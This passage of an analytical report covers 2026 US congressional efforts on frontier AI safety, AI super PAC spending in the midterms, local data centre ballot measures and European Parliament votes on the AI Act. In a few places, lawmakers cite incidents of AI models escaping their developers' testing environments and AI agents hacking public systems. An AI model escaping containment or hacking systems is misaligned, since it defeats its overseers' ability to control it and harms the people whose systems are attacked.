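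| Senate talks | Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Impose a "duty of care" on AI developers | Not introduced by September 29 |

The Senate talks built on a bill that Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, had got through committee in the previous Congress. Senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were meeting a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The year before, New York's Democratic governor had negotiated the removal of a ban on risky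 releases from a state bill. On this point, the bill Thune was helping to write may have been stricter than the one the governor accepted. But Reuters relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, and negotiators often drop the toughest parts of a draft.

The FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes requirements that grow with the size of the developer and include model cards, which summarise what a model can do and how its developer tested it. The office's summary mentions no power to stop a release. The six original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats.

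The bill came out of the broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published in June. In a fact sheet on that draft, Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) proposed that private "independent verification organisations" do much of the checking, because they could adapt faster than a federal regulator. State attorneys general could have seen the companies' confidential filings and enforced the rules alongside the federal attorney general. Trahan's office said this would prevent the federal government from being "a single point of failure". State enforcement addresses the concern that an administration friendly to the industry would not enforce the law. It does less to address the risk that verifiers would go easy on companies whose business they need.

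Each bill gives oversight to a different department. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department, where she says oversight would be "out in the open" and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Each side has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, so the dispute is not between the parties.

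### What the sponsors say the danger is

Most sponsors of the bills talk about what AI systems have done or might do, and say little about the people who own them. In a September letter demanding a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public websites and systems, Solender reported. Their only criticism of the industry was that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

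Hawley has elsewhere accused AI of installing a rich elite, but he sounded quite different when asking colleagues to pass this bill. He told reporters he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it". A Republican senator could support that without attacking the president or business.

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were just as careful. None of the six named a company or an executive in the announcement or cited an executive's warning. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Citing a real incident had also worked better than citing executives in Engagious' focus groups. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect. Scott Franklin, a Florida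 Republican, stressed that the bill would cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and would spare start-ups.

Cruz publicly complained about state governments, saying a federal standard would have to deal with a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", though he also wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, blamed permissive colleagues and urged them on the Senate floor to stop "saying the industry can do what it wants". The two might agree on independent testing, but they disagree about what has gone wrong.

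### From momentum to standstill in September

On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By the next day, Cantwell had raised concerns on X and the talks were in trouble over how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

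As warnings from AI employees and executives dominated the news, Speaker Mike Johnson responded in television interviews on September 13 that the companies, not Congress, had to make the technology safe. The next day, Trump called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 15, Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said. He also ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying the United States would lose its lead over China.

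Thune still called his bill with Klobuchar the "right approach" that day, but doubted it would gain support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch.

House members without power over the schedule pressed for action. Reps. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, announced on September 16 in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A week later the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of House members from both parties, wrote to Trump as he met Xi Jinping. It asked the administration to lead international work on safety standards and to coordinate with China on testing and incident reports. A president can pursue both without an act of Congress,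 so the request did not depend on the speaker.

By September 29, the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

### Substance, leaders and the calendar

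The obstacles differed between the chambers. In the Senate, the 53 Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to reach the 60-vote threshold, so disagreement over substance could stop a bill even though the majority leader was one of its authors. Cantwell objected to a light-touch approach and to preemption by a weak federal standard. She was not in the talks, but she was the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle the bill, so other Democrats could hardly ignore her.

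Senator Maria Cantwell's position hardened during 2026. Earlier that year she had co-sponsored a bill with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to develop voluntary testing standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the plan she published on October 7. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, including standards for dealing with loss of control. Government and outside testers would check the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. Developers would have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves itself or other models without human instruction. The plan did not specify penalties, though an aide mentioned both civil and criminal ones.

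Cantwell's aide said she wanted bipartisan legislation, but the White House and some Republicans in Congress were emphasising voluntary standards and self-regulation. The two sides were therefore further apart on policy in October than when she was working with Young.

A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, and leadership mattered more there. The speaker and his allies largely control what reaches the floor, and Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were evenly split between the parties, which suggests that it could have attracted votes from both, but nobody knows how many. House Democrats had rejected its June forerunner, mainly over preemption, and Roll Call found that in September no bill had a critical mass of support. However, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, cited Trahan's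 work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

Limited time on the calendar was a constraint, but leaders made room for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which deals with who pays for the electricity infrastructure that data centres need. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it on June 18, five weeks before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52–0, and leaders scheduled it for the last week before the recess under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

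That bill was much less demanding. It would have required state regulators to consider making large data centres pay the full cost of the infrastructure built for them, but regulators could have decided against it. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called the measure relatively toothless and described it as the only AI-related action Congress could plausibly take before the election. The comparison shows that a shortage of time cannot fully explain the inaction on frontier AI, but not that the FRONTIER Act would have passed with the same treatment. A unanimous committee vote is easier to get for a study of electricity costs than for audits of the country's most valuable companies.

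Solender points out that crises can revive cooperation between the parties. After the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, all of which President Biden wanted. In September 2026, however, the president denied that there was a crisis, and a Republican who voted for a frontier AI law would have risked a fight with him over a bill he might well veto.

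Some Republicans took that risk in public statements, though not in a vote. Thom Tillis, who was retiring from the Senate, rejected the word "hoax". Spencer Cox, Utah's governor, said on television that the federal government needed "a much bigger role". Even the administration was less united than Trump's post implied. Kevin Hassett told Fox that the administration was studying a kill switch, which Lieu and Moran wanted to require by law.

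### Committees, a caucus and calls for a pause

After the election gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January, members began arguing over how the next Congress should handle AI. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends.

On November 19, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and Moran. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), a release from Whitesides's office, promised that the caucus would champion safety legislation. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members after security incidents. Its founders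 cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's admission that its own models had also escaped testing environments. A caucus cannot advance a bill and joining one takes little commitment, so the seven Republicans' membership suggests interest but does not mean they would vote for a bill.

Whitesides said that Washington too often treats the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Some senators on the Democratic side were moving closer to a ban. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Bernie Sanders had declared AI a national emergency and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Popli's *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called on December 7 for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models,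 building data centres and selling powerful chips to China.

Slotkin argued from national security and compared AI with nuclear power, which Republicans may find easier to accept than Sanders's attacks on oligarchs. Combining a pause with a ban on chip sales also answers part of the objection that China would catch up. But Republicans who want more regulation have ruled out stopping development. Cox rejected a moratorium in the same interview in which he asked for a bigger federal role. Johnson had responded to the September warnings by attacking a moratorium, although none of the four bipartisan efforts would have imposed one. More prominent calls for a pause make it easier for him to present a bill about audits as a step towards one. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide federal pause.

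Slotkin also proposed a bipartisan joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. Unlike most joint committees, the 1946 committee could write legislation. It is an awkward model for anyone worried about regulatory capture, because critics came to see it as a promoter of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

Other Democrats want a select committee, a special panel within one chamber. Lieu had privately suggested one for the House. Keith (2026) reported on September 29, in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, that Ben Ray Luján had called for a bipartisan one in the Senate. Ruben Gallego wanted its hearings to cover workers, children, privacy, elections and energy as well as national security, according to his office. Such a panel might stop the existing committees from fighting over AI, or it might neglect catastrophic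 risk because it has so many other issues to cover.

John Hickenlooper made a more partisan case for a select committee. In a letter to the two rivals for Senate majority leader, released by Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) on the day the House caucus started, he wrote that the committee would position Democrats "as the party Americans trust to act in their best interests". He also asked for a "day-one plan" covering outside evaluation, cyberattacks and biological risks, and wanted colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Slotkin told Time that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing". Such claims may help Democrats win the next election, but any law the next Congress passes will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

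### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out what he wanted from Congress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause, but he wrote on X that he would be open to a verifiable one that was "truly global" and included China, though he thought it unlikely.

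David Sacks, a Trump adviser and technology investor, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In September he had told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Saunders quotes both remarks.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, made a similar complaint without sharing Sacks's enthusiasm for the industry. He wrote that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through political committees, and that consumers suffer as a result. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he said. Sacks's complaint is a reason to reject the rules, while Massie wanted a president and cabinet secretaries who would break the pattern, so he objected more to who was making the rules than to the rules themselves.

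Parts of Amodei's plan do fit the classic model of regulatory capture. A company with Anthropic's revenue can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), both of which would hold back Chinese rivals. These measures have the clearest commercial benefit of any in his plan, and many Republicans already support restrictions on China.

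The waiting period and the power to block training do not fit the model well. They would first restrict the companies with the strongest AI systems, including Anthropic. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. A common limit might win agreement from established firms that want to lock in their position, but also from competitors who each believe the race is dangerous and would lose too much by quitting on their own.

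Sacks ignores this second possibility when he suggests that the companies simply slow down. A company that waits 90 days while its rivals carry on loses customers and does little for safety, since somebody else builds the model anyway. An agreement between competitors to slow down together could breach antitrust law. The companies had asked for a bill on antitrust, and Saunders notes that Congress had already written one.

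Sponsors of the bipartisan bills had answered the charge of capture before Amodei published his plan. Franklin argued that the FRONTIER Act leaves start-ups alone because it covers only companies that spend heavily on AI research. This addresses the fear of shutting out small competitors, but not Massie's fear that large companies will write weak rules for themselves. Meeting that concern requires outside testing and enforcement that companies cannot control. Hawley and Blumenthal's government testing programme comes closer to doing so.

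### Whom the industry's support persuaded

There has been no roll call vote, so statements are the only evidence of whether the industry's support for regulation won votes. That support clearly drew attention, and bipartisan proposals multiplied in the week after the September warnings. But lawmakers were also reacting to incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments or hacked other systems, which several sponsors cited.

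The executives' requests for regulation seem to have weakened the case for a law among Republican leaders, although business support would usually reassure Republicans that the rules are workable. Johnson argued that companies worried about their own products could be trusted to restrain themselves without a law, and said that if they wanted to slow down, they should.

Some rank-and-file Republicans still cared about industry involvement. Tillis wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves in a kind of Manhattan Project, after which Congress "could codify some" of the results. Such a law would resemble California's SB 53, which turned companies' voluntary practices into duties, and would be open to the same accusation of capture. Massie, who distrusts the companies, moved in the other direction, but he leaves Congress in January.

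Democrats were more receptive to the warnings about AI than to the executives who issued them. Cantwell went from supporting voluntary standards to supporting compulsory ones within the year. Hickenlooper cited AI experts' warnings of a catastrophe and proposed considering a ban on systems that improve themselves, but he also warned of "massive concentrations of wealth". Republican leaders barely changed their positions. The warnings may therefore have widened the gap between the parties' negotiating positions while making a law seem more urgent.

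## What did the 2026 midterms show about campaigning against the AI industry?

Candidates who ran against the AI industry did very well on November 3, 2026, but so did Democrats of almost every kind. Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Committees on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent more than $70 million on the elections. In competitive races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of their AI money did.

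### The rival super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network wants one federal law that overrides state rules and that it set out to punish lawmakers who push for those rules. It has one arm for supporting Democrats and another for supporting Republicans.

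Public First launched a few months later to counter it and copied its two-party structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC backing Democrats and Defending Our Values backing Republicans. Anthropic stipulated that its $40 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, could not be spent on elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

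The condition on Anthropic's gift is less of a barrier than it sounds. The nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money could have come from other donors, but a large gift for public education frees other money for campaigns. The Effective Altruism Forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* complained that Public First had not disclosed who was ultimately funding its super PACs. Such secrecy makes it easier to accuse safety campaigners of regulatory capture.

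Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had far less money and a different aim. They wanted to make AI money a liability for any politician who accepts it. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, and AI company employees and teachers' unions help fund it. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy.

Their approach had one success before anyone voted. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). The donation was about twenty times the $1.2 million that Guardrails Alliance announced for its first general-election advertisements. The withdrawal is easier to credit to the campaign than any election result, although the employees' public warnings in September probably added to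 the pressure.

### How much they spent

Published spending totals run from $72 million to nearly $300 million because they count different things. Gage uses figures from the news site Transformer, whose tracker draws on Federal Election Commission filings. By that count, industry committees spent $27.9 million and safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million, so supporters of stricter rules outspent the industry. Stan's figure of $79 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two trackers probably classify some committees differently.

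The widely quoted $250 million in spending includes money from cryptocurrency companies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of it to crypto, leaving roughly $80 million for AI, which agrees with the tracker. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* gives a larger figure because it also counts Big Tech and online betting companies. On fundraising, a CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), reported in July that the AI groups had raised more than $200 million.

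| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' spending for or against candidates, to November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| $294 million | Political spending by crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies | Public Citizen |
| Over $200 million | Money the AI groups said they had raised by July | Rep. Lieu's office |

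Counting AI and crypto money together also distorts the results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million on the losing side. Most of that was crypto money in Ohio, where crypto committees spent more than $64 million against the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won his Senate race. The AI industry's largest loss was much smaller. It spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

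### The industry's retreat to safe seats

The two company-funded networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on competitive races. By late October, according to Sledge's analysis, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

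White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a committee gives modest sums to near-certain winners to reward their loyalty and raise its own success rate. The crypto network Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The higher-spending House candidate wins more than 90 percent of the time, but Fortune (2026) notes that lopsided races inflate this figure too, and that campaign finance experts regard money more as a symptom of a strong campaign than as its cause.

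### What the advertisements were about

The general election's most prominent attacks on AI concerned data centres and the cost of living. Andrews's advertisements called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as a puppet of the president, more interested in his data centre than in her constituents' expenses, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A billboard for a Democratic House candidate in Minnesota read "We need lower prices, not data centers".

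These messages blame elites, but the harm they describe is a higher bill or an unwanted building. None of these examples mentioned catastrophic risk, and nobody appears to have counted how many advertisements did. Guardrails Alliance does campaign for strong safety rules, as well as for workers' rights and against billionaires' spending on elections.

Industry committees had their own reasons to avoid the subject of AI. The forum post on AI spending found that they kept their policy agenda separate from their campaign message, which left voters unsure who was behind an advertisement. In Kansas, however, the pro-industry Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The ad thus cast left-wing politicians as the culprits. The Republican it supported, Senator Roger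 Marshall, lost, though AI groups had spent only $81,000 on him.

Attacking data centres may not have helped the candidates who did it most. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis on X which found that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns in difficult races may also have been the most likely to run these ads. Either explanation would make the comparison a poor measure of how well the message worked.

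### Two sponsors of safety laws

Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million in total primary spending. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

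Leading the Future had promised to punish sponsors of state rules, so it could present Bores's loss as a warning to other state legislators. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. The industry also did not outspend Bores's side, which had nearly twice as much money. The race shows that sponsoring a safety law can attract heavy spending against the sponsor, and that safety donors will spend even more in the sponsor's defense, which may not be enough.

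It is harder to tell whether the money itself hurt him. A candidate who accuses AI companies of buying elections is in an awkward position when his largest supporter is a network backed by an AI company. But many voters probably did not follow who was paying for what, and he might have lost by more without the help.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, was giving up. Public First supported Wiener. His record on AI did not stop him from winning, but the race is a weak test because the district is overwhelmingly Democratic and he had long been a prominent state senator known for much besides AI.

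Bores and Wiener both ran in rich, liberal cities where their main rivals were unlikely to attack AI regulation. Their races are weak evidence about whether sponsoring a frontier AI law would help or hurt a legislator in a closely divided district, and no evidence about how it would affect a Republican.

### Forty of 41 local measures

The 41 measures on data centres were local, spread across ten states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Voters in Granville, Piqua and several other Ohio communities approved outright bans, while others, such as Defiance and Sunbury, banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts. Some Illinois measures were advisory. The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota. These counts depend a little on definitions, since the 41 include a Kansas measure about battery storage, and Reason counted two industry wins instead of one.

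Voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development. Residents interviewed in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complained about noise, water and property values. University of Massachusetts researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that, of 1,000 adults asked in August to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life.

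The researchers also found that 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed having data centres in their communities. A cross-party coalition of voters therefore exists and can win, but its members agree about buildings they can see. Blocking a data centre in Ohio does not make a frontier model safer if the company builds elsewhere, and a voter can support a local ban without having a view on testing models for dangerous abilities.

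### What the exit poll asked

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent rated "AI and data centers" as crucial to their vote or a major factor in it. Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe the question as being about "AI data centers", which is narrower. The CBS article adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. The result is therefore evidence about opposition to data centres and does not measure concern about catastrophic risk.

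Adding "crucial" and "major" together also makes the issue look more decisive than it was, because a voter could call several issues major factors. When an NBC poll in October asked people to choose the single most important issue facing the country, 3 percent chose AI data centres. Reason points out that this was still far more than in 2024, and that data centres may have added to anger about prices, which more voters chose as the top issue.

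Opposition to data centres helped Democrats, since most people who opposed one in their community voted for them. But according to CBS News, most Republicans were also opposed and still voted overwhelmingly for their party. In the national exit poll published in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), 93 percent of self-identified Republicans voted for their party's House candidate. If data centres changed any votes, they were probably those of independents.

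A separate Hart Research exit poll, commissioned by the advocacy group Climate Power, found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Voters may trust a party more on an issue without voting for it for that reason, and Climate Power wants candidates to campaign on the subject.

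Democrats attacked the rich in the campaign, but their share of the vote varied little by income. They won 56 percent of voters with family incomes under $50,000, 53 percent of those between $50,000 and $100,000, and 54 percent of those above $100,000. The gap by education was much larger, with Democrats winning 62 percent of college graduates and 47 percent of everyone else.

### Separating AI from the wave

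Democrats would probably have won easily without AI as an issue. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a poll of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, they led the House vote by 53 to 44 percent. Only 38 percent approved of Trump's performance, and 64 percent thought the country was on the wrong track. The University of Massachusetts researchers suggest that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry contributed to the defeat. This is plausible, but their survey measured attitudes to data centres, not why people voted as they did.

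Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were boosters. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were boosters too. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be as well, whatever voters thought about AI. The count also included only those 15 losses, and Democrats went on to flip more than 40 seats.

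A better comparison is between candidates of the same party with different kinds of AI money. The table covers the main races that Gage, Curi and White identify and leaves out safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz won; Gomez lost | Graham, Flint, Feely and Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | Ricketts won; De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost |
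| Alliance for a Better Future | None | Collins, Rogers, Hinson and Marshall lost |

Twelve of the 13 Republicans lost, including four of the five whom the safety network supported. Five of the six Democrats won. The exception, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres, not to a Republican. In one Florida district, the two networks swapped their usual parties. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who defeated Scott Singer, the Republican whom Public First backed.

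The same pattern undercuts the populists' claim to a perfect record. Gage counts 11 defeats among the 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed, but this counts Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave against the party. Gomez's defeat is the only one the wave cannot explain. Guardrails Alliance may have helped to beat him, but an incumbent can lose to a challenger from the left for many reasons.

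The Democratic win in South Carolina's Senate race is the best evidence for the view that attacking the industry mattered, because Republicans seldom lose Senate races there. Yet Democrats also flipped Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, and won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after years or decades of Republican control. All three new governors had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But they also campaigned on other positions, and each ran against an unpopular president's party.

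### Finding Republican partners after the wave

Public First wanted both parties to take up AI safety. After the election, it had several Democratic allies but, among the Republicans in these races, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Trump can still veto a safety law, so the network's success with Democrats does not solve its main problem.

The defeats also removed some Republicans who had been willing to work with Democrats. Susan Collins, who had supported striking the moratorium on state AI laws, lost her Senate seat. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who had co-chaired the Problem Solvers Caucus and whom Newsweek had scored as a booster, lost his House seat. The remaining Republicans mostly represent safer districts, where a primary challenger is a greater threat than a Democratic opponent.

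That makes Republican primaries more important for a cross-partisan strategy. All five Republicans whom Public First supported won their primaries, so backing from a safety network at least did not prevent them from winning. Few primary voters can have known where the money came from, and Ricketts was an incumbent senator. Still, the network could try the same approach in safe Republican seats, where the nominee would win even in a strong Democratic year.

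Populist groups offer legislators a different incentive, to avoid AI money and the advertisements that come with it. Republicans could respond by becoming tougher on the industry, but they could do that by opposing data centres without supporting any rule for frontier models. They could also conclude that the groups are Democratic committees under another name, since all six of Tomorrow Together's targets were Republicans. Guardrails Alliance's decision to oppose Gomez does more to counter that suspicion than its choice of other targets.

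Joining the two causes also makes it harder to win Republican support in Congress. In Newsweek's scores, the parties' average positions were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but not on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The scores rely partly on public statements, and members have cast few votes on AI. If the scores are roughly right, though, a frontier AI bill has a better chance of winning Republican legislators when its sponsors keep it separate from data centres, even though data centres are what their voters are angriest about.

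## How have parties in the European Parliament voted on AI rules?

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. In June 2026 it voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to delay and simplify parts of the Act. Centre-right, centre-left and liberal members supplied most of the yes votes both times, although by 2026 the centre-right could have sought a majority with parties to its right instead. Warnings of catastrophe helped bring the most powerful AI models under the Act in 2023. By 2026 members were mostly arguing about whether the rules held back European companies.

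### The groups and their votes

The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), had 184 of the 718 sitting members in June 2026. The centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) had 136 and the liberal Renew Europe had 77, which gave the three a majority. The groups to their left are The Left and Greens/EFA, an alliance of greens and regionalists. The groups to their right are the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), which includes Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, and Patriots for Europe (PfE), which includes the parties of Marine Le Pen and Viktor Orbán. Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN), built around Alternative for Germany, is further right.

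The EPP and the three groups to its right held 377 seats in June 2026, enough for a majority. In March 2024, the EPP, ECR and Identity and Democracy, then the main far-right group, held 305 of 705 seats, too few for a majority.

The table gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order. The 2024 figures are from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the June 2026 figures are from the same site's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The March 2026 figures are a count of the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026).

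| Group | AI Act, March 13, 2024 | Opening position on changes, March 26, 2026 | Final changes, June 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4, 21, 4 | 9, 25, 3 | 8, 31, 2 |
| Greens/EFA | 58, 6, 0 | 38, 7, 3 | 35, 2, 9 |
| S&D | 129, 0, 1 | 101, 2, 3 | 114, 4, 11 |
| Renew Europe | 80, 2, 7 | 57, 0, 12 | 57, 0, 11 |
| EPP | 153, 1, 4 | 167, 0, 0 | 167, 0, 1 |
| ECR | 38, 8, 13 | 74, 0, 0 | 13, 0, 62 |
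| Identity and Democracy | 41, 1, 11 | No longer existed | No longer existed |
| PfE | Did not yet exist | 83, 0, 0 | 20, 6, 51 |
| ESN | Did not yet exist | 25, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 22 |
| Non-attached members | 20, 7, 9 | 15, 11, 0 | 9, 14, 5 |
| Total | 523, 46, 49 | 569, 45, 23 | 423, 57, 174 |

Parliament voted on creating the rules in 2024 and on loosening most of the rules in question in 2026. The Left voted no both times, first against the Act and then against weakening it.

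### How the most powerful models came under the Act

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. It banned some uses, such as social scoring, and imposed duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and policing. This scheme suited general-purpose models poorly because they could do thousands of different things. National governments had begun discussing the problem before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it hard to ignore.

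In April 2023, twelve members working on the Act wrote a letter responding to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. The Act's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei of S&D and Dragoş Tudorache of Renew, were among them. The members rejected the more alarmist parts of the institute's letter, but shared some of its concerns and promised rules for very powerful models. They were already drafting such rules, so the institute's letter probably added urgency rather than giving them the idea.

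Sam Altman's message was less straightforward. In May 2023, he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, but he also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He dropped that threat within days.

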